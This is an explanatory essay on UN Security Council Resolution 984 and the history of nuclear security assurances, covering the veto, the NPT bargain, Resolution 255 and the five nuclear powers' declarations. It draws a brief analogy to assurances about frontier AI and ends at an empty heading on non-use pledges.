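# UN Security Council Resolution 984: security assurances that a veto can block, and what they teach about AI agreements

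## What is a security assurance, and how does the Council's veto work?

The United Nations Security Council, the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security, adopted Resolution 984 on 11 April 1995. The resolution concerns the protection of countries that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of those weapons. One month after the resolution, the treaty's parties decided to extend the NPT indefinitely. In the resolution's official text, *Security assurances* (UN Security Council, 1995), the Council acknowledged that countries without nuclear weapons have a legitimate interest in knowing that it would act if someone attacked or threatened them with such weapons.

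A country gives up a weapon, or agrees never to build one, and other countries promise to help it if anyone attacks or threatens it with that weapon. Much of the promised help depends on a decision of the Security Council, where China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each block most decisions alone. Those five are also the only countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. The country's most likely attacker may therefore be able to veto that help.

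Ukraine was in this position in the 1990s. When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained on Ukrainian territory. Ukraine had no independent operational control over them, but its government asked what would provide for the country's security once they were gone, as Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who took part in the negotiations, recalled in a panel discussion (Brookings, *The Budapest Memorandum at 20*, 2014). In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Russia and Britain gave Ukraine a set of assurances. The memorandum provided for an appeal to the Security Council if Ukraine was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons. Yet Russia holds a veto there, and archival research published by the Wilson Center shows that Ukraine's leaders worried most about Russia as they gave up the arsenal.

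### Assurances and guarantees

A negative assurance is a promise not to use a given weapon against a state. A positive assurance is a promise to help a state that is attacked or threatened with that weapon. Knopf (2010), in *Security Assurances*, treats both as attempts by a sender to convince a recipient that it will not harm the recipient's security or allow others to harm it.

A nuclear power can keep a negative assurance by not using its nuclear weapons, but to keep a positive one it has to act in another country's crisis, at some sacrifice and perhaps against another nuclear power. Knopf points out that the two promises can also conflict. If the promised help is a "nuclear umbrella", a threat to retaliate with nuclear weapons on a friend's behalf, the helper needs a sizeable arsenal at the ready, which makes its promises not to use those weapons less convincing to everyone else. Knopf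 thinks that conventional forces, missile defences or non-military aid might ease the conflict.

Neither promise has to be legally binding. NTI's *Proposed Internationally Legally-Binding Negative Security Assurances (NSAs)* describes the five nuclear powers' pledges of non-use as non-binding, limited in scope or qualified in some way. Protocols to the treaties that set up nuclear-weapon-free zones, beginning with Latin America's in 1967, do contain binding pledges, but the nuclear powers have not ratified all of these protocols. Positive assurances also vary in who decides whether the help comes. A Council-routed assurance is a positive assurance whose promised help depends on a Security Council decision.

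An alliance guarantee is a stronger commitment. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, quoted in the Public International Law & Policy Group's *“Security Guarantees” for Ukraine* (2025), an armed attack on one NATO member in Europe or North America "shall be considered an attack against them all", and each ally will assist the victim. This applies whatever weapon is used, and the allies can act without a Council decision. Pifer explained at the Brookings panel that, for Americans, a guarantee means a commitment of military force. Ukraine received an assurance, and he said its government understood that the 82nd Airborne was not coming. He later added, in Brookings' *One more time on avoiding a new Cold War* (2015), that the word "assurance" limited the American response to a Russian violation but did not mean there would be none.

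Ukrainian and Russian each use a single word for both "guarantee" and "assurance". Pifer recalled that in Moscow in January 1994, he and the heads of the two delegations agreed that the word would carry the sense of the English "assurance". Few people outside the meeting knew of this agreement. Oleksandr Zaytsev, a Ukrainian historian on the same panel as Pifer, admitted that he and most of his compatriots had believed they held guarantees, and that almost nobody had read the document.

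Wording accounts for only part of the difference, though. As Pifer noted, Article 5 does not prescribe a specific action either, and each ally responds as it thinks fit. Robert Einhorn, the panel's third speaker, said a guarantee's strength comes largely from what backs it, such as troops stationed on the ally's soil, defence cooperation, a long political relationship, or even an interest in oil. Saudi Arabia had no defence treaty with the United States, but American forces still drove Iraq out of Kuwait when the Iraqi army there threatened the kingdom.

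Knopf reasonably classes alliance commitments as one type of positive assurance, but evidence about one type does not carry over to the others. The three statistical studies he reviews find that a defence pact with a nuclear power makes a state somewhat less likely to seek nuclear weapons, though the result is statistically significant only in some versions of each model. None of the three measures the effect of a promise without an alliance. Yet the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, notes that assurances mattered especially to non-aligned negotiators of the NPT because no superpower had given their countries a guarantee.

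### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article IX of the treaty, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other parties are non-nuclear-weapon states. They undertake not to make or acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and accept safeguards, the inspection and accounting system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (Article III). In exchange, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and a share in the technology (Article IV), and all parties, including the nuclear powers, undertake to negotiate in good faith on disarmament (Article VI). The nuclear powers also promise not to pass their weapons to anyone (Article I). A party may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests (Article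 X).

No article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) promises protection to the states that forgo nuclear weapons. Those states asked for such assurances, but Knopf writes that the nuclear powers refused to put them in the treaty's text, so every existing assurance comes from outside it. The rest of the bargain is under strain too. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, reports that the parties' latest review conference ended in deadlock over Iran, after similar failures in 2015 and 2022. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

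### Seats, votes and the veto

The Security Council has 15 members. The United Nations Charter names five of them as permanent, and the General Assembly, in which all UN members sit, elects the other ten for two-year terms. The permanent five are the same countries as the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, although the treaty defines its five by when they first tested a nuclear device, not by name. The two groups have fully matched only since October 1971, when the People's Republic of China took over the Chinese seat from the government in Taiwan.

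Each member has one vote, and every decision needs nine votes in favour. (Until 31 August 1965, according to a United Nations record of Charter practice, the Council had 11 members and needed seven.) For all matters that are not procedural, Article 27(3) also requires the nine to include "the concurring votes of the permanent members". This gives each permanent member a veto, so a draft fails if any one of them votes against it, even if the other fourteen members vote in favour.

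A blocking coalition is the smallest group whose votes can prevent a decision. A permanent member can block a draft alone, while elected members can do so only if seven of them withhold their support, which leaves at most eight votes in favour.

A permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, although the phrase "concurring votes" seems to require all five to vote yes, and some early legal commentators read it that way. In April 1946 the Soviet Union abstained on a draft about Spain, remarking that a vote against would have made adoption impossible, and the Council treated the draft as adopted. Dozens of similar cases followed, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted the practice in its advisory opinion on Namibia. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*, trace this history and note that a resolution can pass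 even if no permanent member votes for it. This happened in December 1973, when ten members voted for a resolution on a Middle East peace conference, four permanent members abstained and China took no part. A permanent member that is unwilling to help a victim, but also unwilling to stop others from helping, can therefore abstain or take no part in the vote.

The threat of a veto often stops a resolution before it reaches a vote. Security Council Report's *The Veto* (2024) observes that sponsors may never put a draft forward if they expect a permanent member to defeat it. These drafts usually leave no written record, so a count of vetoes cast will understate how much the power prevents.

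### Procedural votes

The Council can decide procedural matters with nine votes, and no member can veto them. According to Security Council Report's *Procedural Vote* (2024), settled practice treats several matters as procedural, including adding an item to the agenda, convening or suspending a meeting, inviting outsiders to speak, and calling an emergency session of the General Assembly.

A permanent member thus cannot always keep an unwelcome subject off the Council's agenda. On 31 January 2022 the United States wanted a public meeting on the Russian troops massing near Ukraine. Russia objected and asked for a vote on the agenda, which is the first business of any formal meeting. Sievers and Daws (2025), in *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000*, record that ten members voted in favour, Russia and China voted against, and three abstained. The meeting went ahead. A proposal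 can also fail without any opposing votes, because it needs nine in favour. In March 2024 Russia sought a meeting on the 25th anniversary of NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, but the proposal failed with three votes in favour and twelve abstentions.

Members sometimes disagree about whether a proposal is procedural. The Council must then settle this "preliminary question", and the veto applies to that decision. An early Polish representative explained why: "whether the matter is procedural or not is not a procedural matter". A permanent member could therefore vote first to have a proposal classed as substantive and then vote it down, a manoeuvre that The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a standard handbook, discusses as the "double veto". Many past disputes were about creating subsidiary bodies, even though the General Assembly had recommended in 1949 that the Council treat this as procedural.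 This matters in practice for a victim, because a team of investigators may be such a body.

### The duty to abstain

The Charter also contains a rule against judging one's own case. Article 27(3) ends with the proviso that "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting", which applies to permanent members too. But the proviso covers only decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under Article 52(3), on settlement through regional bodies. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) lists four conditions that must all hold for abstention to be required: the decision is not procedural, it falls under Chapter VI or Article 52(3), a dispute exists, and a Council member is a party to it.

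The duty to abstain does not apply to sanctions or military force, which fall under Chapter VII. A permanent member that had attacked a non-nuclear-weapon state would formally have to abstain when the Council voted to recommend terms of settlement, but it could lawfully veto any measure to compel it to stop. The duty also does not clearly bind a permanent member that merely protects the attacker, though Council members have at times debated whether "party" should include a state that gives another substantial support. In practice, members have let even this narrow rule fall into disuse.

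### The Charter's powers of enforcement

Five articles of the United Nations Charter determine what the Council can do for a victim and what other states can do without it.

- Article 25 obliges all UN members to accept and carry out the Council's decisions.
- Article 39 has the Council determine whether a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists, and then recommend or decide on measures.
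- Article 41 empowers the Council to order measures short of armed force, such as cutting off trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations.
- Article 42 allows action by air, sea or land forces where the Council considers that measures short of force would be, or have proved, inadequate.
- Article 51 preserves the right of states to defend themselves and one another against an armed attack until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace and security.

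According to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace*, the Council must make an Article 39 determination before it can adopt enforcement measures. A permanent member can veto that determination, so it can block sanctions without waiting for a draft on them. Under Article 51, states may defend a victim without asking the Council first and need only report what they have done. But Article 51 does not require them to act, so a victim without allies may receive no help.

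Knopf sees no reason to limit assurances to nuclear weapons, though he notes that no other field has used them widely. If a state agreed not to develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, others would still have those systems, just as other states still have nuclear weapons when a non-nuclear-weapon state gives up the option. The state might well ask the systems' owners not to use them against it, and to help if someone else did, on terms that the most likely attacker could not block.

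## Why were the assurances given through the Council?

In the 1960s, states that were considering renouncing nuclear weapons offered not to acquire them if the nuclear powers agreed not to attack or threaten them with such weapons, and to come to their aid if someone else did. Bunn and Timerbaev (1993), in *Security Assurances to Non-Nuclear-Weapon States*, summarise this proposal and find it plainly reasonable, although both men had negotiated the NPT for nuclear powers, George Bunn for the United States and Roland Timerbaev for the Soviet Union.

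Most of the bargaining took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee, which the American and Soviet representatives co-chaired. Robert Lambert describes the committee in *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, an official history that the U.S. Department of State released in full in 2018. Five members belonged to NATO, five to the Warsaw Pact, and eight to neither: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). France had a seat but stayed away, and Communist China was not a member of the committee or the United Nations, so only three of the five nuclear powers took part.

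In November 1965 the eight non-aligned members sponsored a General Assembly resolution, adopted without dissent, that called for the treaty to balance the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear powers. To help achieve this, they proposed that the nuclear powers either accept security assurances as a treaty obligation or issue them in a separate declaration. The non-aligned states therefore accepted early on that the assurances might come from outside the treaty, but they did not propose making the promised help depend on a Security Council vote.

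### Why the nuclear powers refused a treaty promise

India had the most pressing reason to ask for assurances, because China had invaded it in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon two years later. The Indian government sent a high-level delegation to the nuclear powers' capitals to seek explicit guarantees against a Chinese nuclear threat, but did not get them. Bunn and Timerbaev give this as one reason India never signed the NPT.

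A promise in the treaty would have covered every party to it. American officials told West Germany in November 1967 that, unlike the North Atlantic Treaty, such a promise would benefit Communist and non-aligned countries. Bunn and Timerbaev describe the result as a global military alliance against all possible nuclear attacks. They knew of no nuclear power that wanted one, and doubted that either the American Congress or the Russian legislature would approve it.

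America's allies were better placed because they already had its protection. But West Germany and Italy worried that the NPT might outlast NATO, leaving them still barred from having nuclear weapons but without that protection. They argued against a treaty of unlimited duration, and the final text left its duration to be decided at a conference in 1995. That conference would give non-nuclear-weapon states their best opportunity to ask again for assurances.

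Some non-aligned governments had their own reservations about direct promises from a nuclear power. George Ignatieff, Canada's representative on the Security Council, explained in June 1968 that they were reluctant to accept any tie that looked like a departure from non-alignment. Help through the Council would not have compromised their non-alignment, because the Council belonged to neither bloc.

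In March 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain decided that assurances belonged "outside the non-proliferation Treaty itself but in close conjunction with it", in action relating to the United Nations. The United Nations Secretariat's *Developments with Regard to Effective International Arrangements to Assure Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (1995) attributes the treaty's lack of any assurance to this decision.

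### How the non-use pledge fell away

Many non-aligned states cared more about a negative assurance than a positive one, and for a time it seemed they might get both. In 1966 the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, proposed a treaty clause banning the use of nuclear weapons against non-nuclear parties that had no such weapons on their territory. The United States kept nuclear weapons in West Germany, so the clause would have left the Soviet Union free to threaten that country even after it joined the NPT. The non-aligned states liked the proposal, but the United States rejected it.

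In December 1967 American negotiators offered a different formula for the planned Council resolution. It ruled out using nuclear weapons against any non-nuclear-weapon state that had given them up, unless that state was engaged in an armed attack assisted by a nuclear power. William Foster, who led the American delegation, told his Soviet counterpart, Ambassador Roshchin, that both sides would presume such assistance in any attack by a NATO or Warsaw Pact country. Each nuclear power could therefore have decided for itself when the pledge no longer applied.

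Yuli Vorontsov of the Soviet embassy told Bunn in February 1968 that the Soviet military would not accept even this formula, or any other that restrained it against West Germany while American weapons were there. He asked how Americans would feel about being barred from using nuclear weapons against a Cuba that housed Soviet ones, and suggested leaving out any non-use pledge. The delegation in Geneva was willing to accept a different pledge in each country's declaration. Officials in Washington preferred no pledge, because a Soviet one in Kosygin's terms would have shown the West Germans and other allies that it did not cover them.

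### A promise that added no commitment

That left the positive assurance. In October 1967 the State Department had sent its delegation a draft Council resolution and a draft declaration. In the accompanying instructions, which Lambert quotes in the U.S. Department of State history, the department wrote that the two texts "would create no new security commitments for nuclear-weapon states". A nuclear power would ask the Council to meet and urge it to take action, military or otherwise. It added that others would expect the same of a nuclear power under the Charter even without any assurances.

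The drafters had worked mainly from earlier Soviet proposals, and added a reference to measures that would "counter" nuclear aggression to make the declaration more attractive without adding to anyone's obligations. Sir Harold Beeley, a British diplomat, asked Foster whether the Americans meant to imply possible military action without committing themselves to it. Foster confirmed this and said the administration had told Congress the same. The United States would also deliver its declaration as an explanation of its vote, "for constitutional reasons", presumably because a binding promise of help would have needed the Senate's consent.

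Only one proposal in these talks suggested action beyond the Security Council. At India's urging, the Soviet Union wanted the declarations to say that no state which threatened or unleashed nuclear war would go unpunished. Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, objected that the Charter contained nothing about punishment, and asked whether a general's threatening speech would call for it. The American delegation gave Washington a stronger reason to refuse: the clause would appear to commit a nuclear power to act against an aggressor whatever the Council decided. That would have been the clause's main attraction for a state that feared a veto, though it would hardly have amounted to a guarantee, since it specified neither a penalty nor who would impose it. After some weeks of bargaining, the two sides agreed that an aggressor "must be aware that its actions are to be countered".

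The negotiators also had to decide who would qualify for help. The first American draft covered any state that had undertaken not to acquire nuclear weapons, which the State Department took to include members of a regional arrangement as effective as the NPT. Canadian and British diplomats wanted a direct link to the NPT, and Beeley asked why the nuclear powers should give away their leverage in advance. Fisher feared that an explicit link would look like coercion. But the Soviet Union insisted on the link, the American delegation advised accepting it, and the final text promised help only to the treaty's parties.

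When the three powers presented the draft in Geneva on 7 March 1968, the non-aligned members showed little enthusiasm. The Swedish representative thought it politically significant that the Americans and Soviets had worked together, but remarked that the mountain had laboured and brought forth a mouse. The Egyptian delegation doubted that its government would be impressed, because it considered the Council's resolutions ineffective. An Indian diplomat, Brajesh Mishra, had already said privately that events in Vietnam and the Middle East showed that no assurance meant much in nuclear relations.

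### Resolution 255 and the question of the veto

The Council took up the draft in June, days after the General Assembly had commended the NPT to governments. In the three operative paragraphs of *Resolution 255 (1968)*, the Council first recognised that nuclear aggression against a non-nuclear-weapon state, or the threat of it, would call for immediate action under the Charter, "above all" by the permanent members that had nuclear weapons. It then welcomed the intention of "certain States" to "provide or support immediate assistance, in accordance with the Charter", to any non-nuclear party to the NPT that became the victim of such an act or threat. Finally, it reaffirmed the right of individual and collective self-defence under Article 51.

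The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had read out their declarations on 17 June, in identical or nearly identical words. Each promised only to "seek immediate Security Council action to provide assistance", which is less than the resolution's second paragraph suggests. Beeley had noticed the mismatch the previous November, when he pointed out that a promise of "immediate assistance" might mean help before the Council had met, but that wording stayed.

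French officials had seen what this meant three months earlier. France was not going to sign the NPT, but as a permanent member it could have vetoed the resolution. In late March the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out the case for and against a veto in a note, *Guarantees for non-nuclear-weapon States, Draft resolution of the Security Council* (1968). According to the note, the sponsors' only concession was to recognise that the Council would need to act at once. They had provided no specific measures for starting such action, so the usual procedures would apply and the permanent members would keep "the right to veto any initiative in this domain".

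The ministry also thought that the draft was directed against China, sorted states into classes that the Charter does not recognize, and put pressure on governments to sign the NPT. It saw a risk to France as well. Any nuclear power in conflict with a non-nuclear state might be denounced as a potential nuclear aggressor. This would hardly trouble the United States or the Soviet Union, but it could hamper a smaller power whose conventional forces were not enough to protect it. The officials argued that France could feel freer to veto the draft because it gave non-nuclear-weapon states no special guarantee.

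They advised against a veto nonetheless, because most non-nuclear-weapon states wanted some such assurance and a veto would force France to explain its own position on using nuclear weapons against them. An abstention would surprise nobody. France abstained, and its representative said that his country did not intend to threaten or attack anyone with its nuclear weapons.

Ignatieff addressed the same doubt in public on 18 June, at the UN Security Council's *Fourteen Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1968), when he replied to those who contended that Council action was by no means assured. He conceded that the resolution and declarations "cannot and do not alter the provisions of the Charter", but he considered them clear evidence that three major nuclear powers intended to act together against nuclear aggression. He also pointed to Article 51, arguing that until the Council had taken the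 necessary measures, a victim could reasonably expect help from one or more of the powers that had made the declarations.

Ignatieff's first argument holds only while the three powers agree. A victim would have most reason to fear a veto when one of them was the attacker or the attacker's friend. His second argument is stronger, because collective self-defence does not require a Council vote. But the declarations only reaffirmed a right to defend the victim, and the American drafters had taken care not to oblige anyone to exercise it.

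Others accepted the offer despite its limits. Denmark's representative said that it provided as much security as the international situation allowed. Paraguay's representative said that "limited guarantees are better than no guarantees at all". He also believed that the resolution gave the assurance legal form, and that the three powers were fulfilling an unavoidable obligation. The State Department, however, had told its own negotiators that there was no new obligation.

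The Council adopted the resolution on 19 June by ten votes to none, one more than it needed. Algeria, Brazil, France, India and Pakistan abstained. India objected that the Charter protects every member of the United Nations, whatever treaties it has signed. The promise to help NPT parties therefore either gave them nothing beyond the help the Council was already bound to give any victim of aggression, or discriminated against members that had not signed the treaty. The French note contains a similar argument, and the State Department's instructions suggest that the promise gave NPT parties nothing extra.

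Giving the assurances through the Council also limited which aggressors they could work against. In 1968, four of the five nuclear powers held a veto. The People's Republic of China did not, because the government in Taiwan still occupied China's seat. Bunn and Timerbaev conclude that the Council was unlikely to act against any nuclear power except China, until it took its seat, and perhaps some future nuclear state. So the arrangement could, at least in principle, have worked against China, the country India feared, until the People's Republic took the seat in 1971 and gained a veto.

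### Attempts to strengthen the promise

Non-nuclear-weapon states kept asking for more. At the 1990 NPT review conference, Egypt submitted a paper that dealt mainly with positive assurances. Egypt wanted a new Council resolution with "a clear indication of the mandatory action" that the Council and the nuclear powers would take if anyone attacked or threatened a non-nuclear party with nuclear weapons. States would have to give the victim immediate assistance, and the victim would be owed reparation or compensation. According to the United Nations Secretariat, Egypt also sought sanctions against any state that used nuclear weapons on a non-nuclear party with no such weapons on its territory.

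Egypt's paper addressed the weakness in Resolution 255, which had left the Council to decide whether and how to act. An agreed list of measures would have made inaction harder to justify, but any sanctions would still have needed a Council vote and could have been vetoed. The conference ended without a final declaration and took no action on the proposal.

The collapse of the Soviet Union left Ukraine and Kazakhstan with nuclear weapons on their soil. At first, their conditions for giving up the weapons included something like an alliance with the United States. In April 1992 the American secretary of state, James Baker, instead referred them to the promise made in 1968 in Resolution 255. He said that under that commitment, NPT parties that faced nuclear threats "would have a friend in court", meaning that the United States would bring the issue to the Security Council.

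Baker's description was accurate, and more modest than the resolution's own language. The United States could keep its promise to bring the issue before the Council even if Russia or China objected, because the Council's agenda is a procedural matter and not subject to veto, but it promised nothing more. Ukraine received the same undertaking in the Budapest Memorandum of 1994.

By then China and France had joined the NPT, so all five permanent members were now nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, but neither newcomer had given a positive assurance. In September 1992 President George H. W. Bush proposed that the Council reaffirm the assurances of 1968, with China and France taking part. Bunn and Timerbaev thought it was time to go further. They noted that the Council had worked for several years with almost no vetoes, but also that Ukraine and Kazakhstan might fear a nuclear-armed Russia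 or China, either of which could veto Council action.

The two former negotiators therefore drafted a new resolution and a joint declaration for the five powers. One sentence in the declaration provided that if the Council met over the use of nuclear weapons against a protected state and failed to act, "a right of individual and collective self-defense will exist". This would not have obliged any state to help. But all five powers would have accepted in advance that states could still defend the victim after a veto, so an attacker among the five would have found it harder to call such help unlawful. Resolution 984, adopted in 1995, did not include the sentence.

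Nearly thirty years after the first request, non-aligned governments were still trying to get an assurance into the NPT, but they no longer relied on that alone. Their foreign ministers, meeting in Cairo in the summer of 1994, called for a binding convention against the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons, and also supported a Council resolution with "effective, unconditional and comprehensive" assurances. In September eleven states, including Egypt, Indonesia, Iran and Mexico, submitted a draft protocol that would have become an integral part of the NPT. Under it, the nuclear powers would simply pledge never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear-weapon states.

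### The timing of the 1995 resolution

The NPT's members were due to decide, at a conference opening in New York on 17 April 1995, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Bunn and Timerbaev had pointed out in 1993 that this gave non-nuclear-weapon states rare leverage, because they could refuse to vote for a long extension unless they received better assurances. Bunn and Timerbaev had recommended a Council resolution before the conference as a first step, perhaps followed by a treaty on negative assurances.

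The nuclear powers issued their declarations on 5 and 6 April, and the Council adopted Resolution 984 on 11 April, six days before the conference opened. According to *Work on nuclear-test ban continues*, a report on that spring's disarmament talks, France, Russia, Britain and the United States also issued a joint statement in Geneva on 6 April calling for the "unconditional and indefinite continuation" of the NPT. China spoke only of a "smooth extension".

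At the UN Security Council's *3514th Meeting* (1995), where members voted on the resolution, the United States denied that the resolution was linked to the treaty's extension. Egypt and Malaysia, which were not Council members that year, suspected that it was. The denial may be true in the narrow sense that no one made the assurances conditional on how a state would vote on the extension. The nuclear powers could also reply that the non-aligned ministers had asked for a Council resolution the year before.

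But the suspicion was well founded. Four of the five powers called for indefinite extension in the same week that they gave their assurances, and everybody involved knew that assurances would be an issue at the conference. There was also a precedent from 1967, when the State Department restricted its draft to states that renounced nuclear weapons because it needed "whatever bargaining leverage we can muster" to win broad adherence to the NPT. A resolution suited that purpose well because the Council could adopt it in a day and no parliament had to ratify it.

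Some governments treated the resolution as a first step. Belarus, which had just renounced the Soviet weapons on its territory by joining the NPT, welcomed it at the conference and said it looked forward to further measures, according to the United Nations (1995) record of the third meeting. On 11 May the parties extended the treaty indefinitely and adopted a decision entitled "Principles and Objectives for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament". In paragraph 8 they took note of Resolution 984 and the five declarations, agreed that "further steps should be considered" to assure non-nuclear-weapon states against nuclear attacks and threats, and added that these steps could take the form of a legally binding instrument.

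The parties set no deadline for those steps and did not oblige anyone to negotiate. They also did not mention the veto or ask for a firmer promise of help. The non-nuclear-weapon states had now renounced nuclear weapons indefinitely, and they could no longer withhold their votes on the treaty's extension to get better terms.

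## What did Resolution 984 commit anyone to?

All fifteen members of the Security Council voted for Resolution 984, whereas five had abstained on Resolution 255 in 1968. The permanent members sponsored the text together, and each had issued its own declaration a few days earlier. The vote showed broad political support, but whether even a unanimous resolution obliges anyone to act depends largely on its wording, and Resolution 984 is worded cautiously.

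When the UN Security Council wants to impose an obligation, it normally writes that it "decides" on a measure, and often that it is acting under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Resolution 984 contains neither phrase. The verbs that introduce its ten operative paragraphs are "takes note", "recognizes", "recognizes further", "notes", "invites", "expresses its intention", "welcomes", "urges", "reaffirms" and "underlines".

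### The ten paragraphs

In paragraph 1, the Council takes note "with appreciation" of the five national declarations. This acknowledges their promises and exceptions without adopting them as the Council's own. The American representative, Edward Gnehm, overstated the effect of taking note when he told the meeting that the resolution "incorporates those assurances, directly or by reference".

In paragraph 2 the Council recognises that non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT have a "legitimate interest" in receiving assurances that the Council, and above all its nuclear-armed members, will act at once if they suffer nuclear aggression or the threat of it. The paragraph does not give those assurances. Egypt's representative, Nabil Elaraby, objected to this at the Council meeting and asked for protection "as a matter of right and not as a recognition of an interest". Resolution 255 had been firmer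 on this point, because in it the Council recognised that nuclear aggression would itself call for immediate action.

Paragraph 3 comes closest to a commitment. Any state may bring nuclear aggression, or a threat of it, to the Council's attention. The Council also recognises that its nuclear-armed permanent members "will bring the matter immediately to the attention of the Council" and will seek Council action to help the victim. The verb is still "recognizes", but the permanent members wrote the text and voted for it, and Gnehm described this part as something the nuclear-weapon states "promise". A victim can therefore expect five powerful states to put its case on the agenda and ask for help, but the paragraph doesn't promise that help will follow.

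In paragraph 4 the Council notes the means it has for assisting a victim, including an investigation and "appropriate measures to settle the dispute and restore international peace and security". That last phrase could cover sanctions and military force, but the Council names neither, and it already had all these powers. Some delegates read the paragraph more optimistically than others. Hungary's representative spoke of measures that the Council "would take" after a nuclear attack. Gnehm, speaking for one of the sponsors, said the Council "will consider taking" them, and the British representative, Sir David Hannay, said they "might be taken".

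Paragraphs 5 and 6 concern the aftermath of an attack. The Council invites UN members to respond if the victim asks for technical, medical, scientific or humanitarian assistance, and affirms its readiness to consider what is needed. It also expresses its intention to recommend "appropriate procedures" for compensation from the aggressor, again if the victim asks. It does not provide compensation itself or order the aggressor to pay. Egypt wanted reparation to be mandatory, and Ukraine wanted the procedures to cover third countries also harmed by the attack. Iran's representative, Kamal Kharrazi, thought the passage on technical help suited victims of an accident like Chernobyl better than victims of a nuclear attack.

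In paragraph 7 the Council welcomes the intention of "certain States" to provide or support immediate assistance. It does not name these states, and it had already used the phrase "certain States" in 1968.

The last three paragraphs add little for a victim. The Council urges all states to negotiate on disarmament, as Article VI of the NPT already requires of the treaty's parties, and underlines that the issues remain "of continuing concern". It also reaffirms the right of individual and collective self-defence under Article 51. Goldblat (2002), in *NPT and the Security of NNWS*, warns that a nuclear power might cite this reference to justify a nuclear response to any armed attack, even a purely conventional one, as though the right of self-defence had no limits. Nothing in the text suggests that the Council intended this reading, but the Council did not rule it out.

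### Threats and attacks

A state that faces a nuclear threat gets less from the resolution than a state that has suffered a nuclear attack. Three paragraphs cover both situations: paragraph 2, on the interest in immediate Council action; paragraph 3, on the permanent members' undertaking to raise the matter; and paragraph 7, on the help that "certain States" intend to give. Paragraph 4 probably does too, because it refers to assistance for "such" a state, which seems to mean the state described in paragraph 3. But the invitation to send medical and other aid in paragraph 5 and the passage on compensation in paragraph 6 apply only after an attack.

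Limiting aid to victims makes sense for compensation, since the "loss, damage or injury" must result from an act of aggression, but less sense for technical and medical assistance. A threatened government might well want radiation detectors, stocks of medicine or advice on sheltering its people before an attack, and the Council did not invite anyone to supply them. The resolution's text does not support Goldblat's summary, which extends this assistance to threatened states.

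The Council also did not define a threat, so the question Adrian Fisher raised in the 1960s about a general's threatening speech still had no answer. The threat must also be one of "aggression". A nuclear power that warned a neighbour of nuclear strikes would almost certainly call this deterrence or self-defence, and the Council would have to reject that claim before treating the neighbour as a victim.

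### Five declarations of help

Four of the five declarations contain a positive assurance, and the wording differs more than the sponsors' references to a common assurance suggest. The table draws on the texts in MCIS CNS's *NPT Briefing Book* (2010) and on Russia's letter sending its declaration to the United Nations.

| State | What it declared about help | Action outside the Council | Who qualifies |
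|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Declares an "intention to provide or support" immediate help, within the terms of the Charter | Possible, since the sentence does not mention the Council | NPT parties that comply with the treaty |
| United Kingdom | Reaffirms its intention to seek immediate Council action to provide assistance | After an attack, would be prepared to respond to a request for technical, medical, scientific or humanitarian aid | NPT parties |
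| France | Pledges to inform the Council immediately and to act within it so that it takes immediate steps to help | None specified | NPT parties |
| China | Undertakes to act within the Council so that it helps the victim and imposes "strict and effective sanctions" on the attacker | None specified | Non-nuclear-weapon states, including those bound by a commitment comparable to the NPT |
| Russia | Describes the help provided for in the joint draft resolution, but makes no separate national promise | None specified | NPT parties, under the draft |

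Only the American declaration expresses an intention to "provide or support" help, so the "certain States" of paragraph 7 may be just the United States, and perhaps Britain, which offered humanitarian aid. "Provide or support" is a loose phrase, because a government can "support" assistance by voting for it. The American declaration also says that the nuclear powers would have to act "through the Security Council".

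China went furthest on consequences for the attacker. It alone mentioned sanctions, and it did not limit its protection to parties to the NPT. But sanctions require a Council decision, so China was promising to seek them through the Council. France likewise promised to seek action by the Council. Only Britain specified a kind of practical aid that it was ready to give by itself, though it wrote "prepared to" and limited the offer to the period after an attack.

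Lavrov (1995), then Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, enclosed the Russian declaration as two annexes to *Letter dated 6 April 1995 from the Permanent Representative*. The annex headed as a statement of the Foreign Ministry is a single sentence on when Russia will not use nuclear weapons. In the other, a ministry representative recalls that the Russian president had proposed a new Council resolution, reports that the five powers have agreed on a draft, and summarises it. The summary includes the promise that the nuclear powers will take nuclear aggression to the Council and seek help for the victim, but the ministry attributes that promise to the draft and does not repeat it as Russia's own undertaking.

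Russia's positive assurance of 1995 therefore depends entirely on what paragraph 3 of the resolution commits it to. Britain expressly reaffirmed its 1968 promise, but Russia did not mention the Soviet declaration of that year. Ukraine had a stronger assurance on paper than most states, because Russia had already promised it in the Budapest Memorandum to seek Council action.

### The non-use pledges

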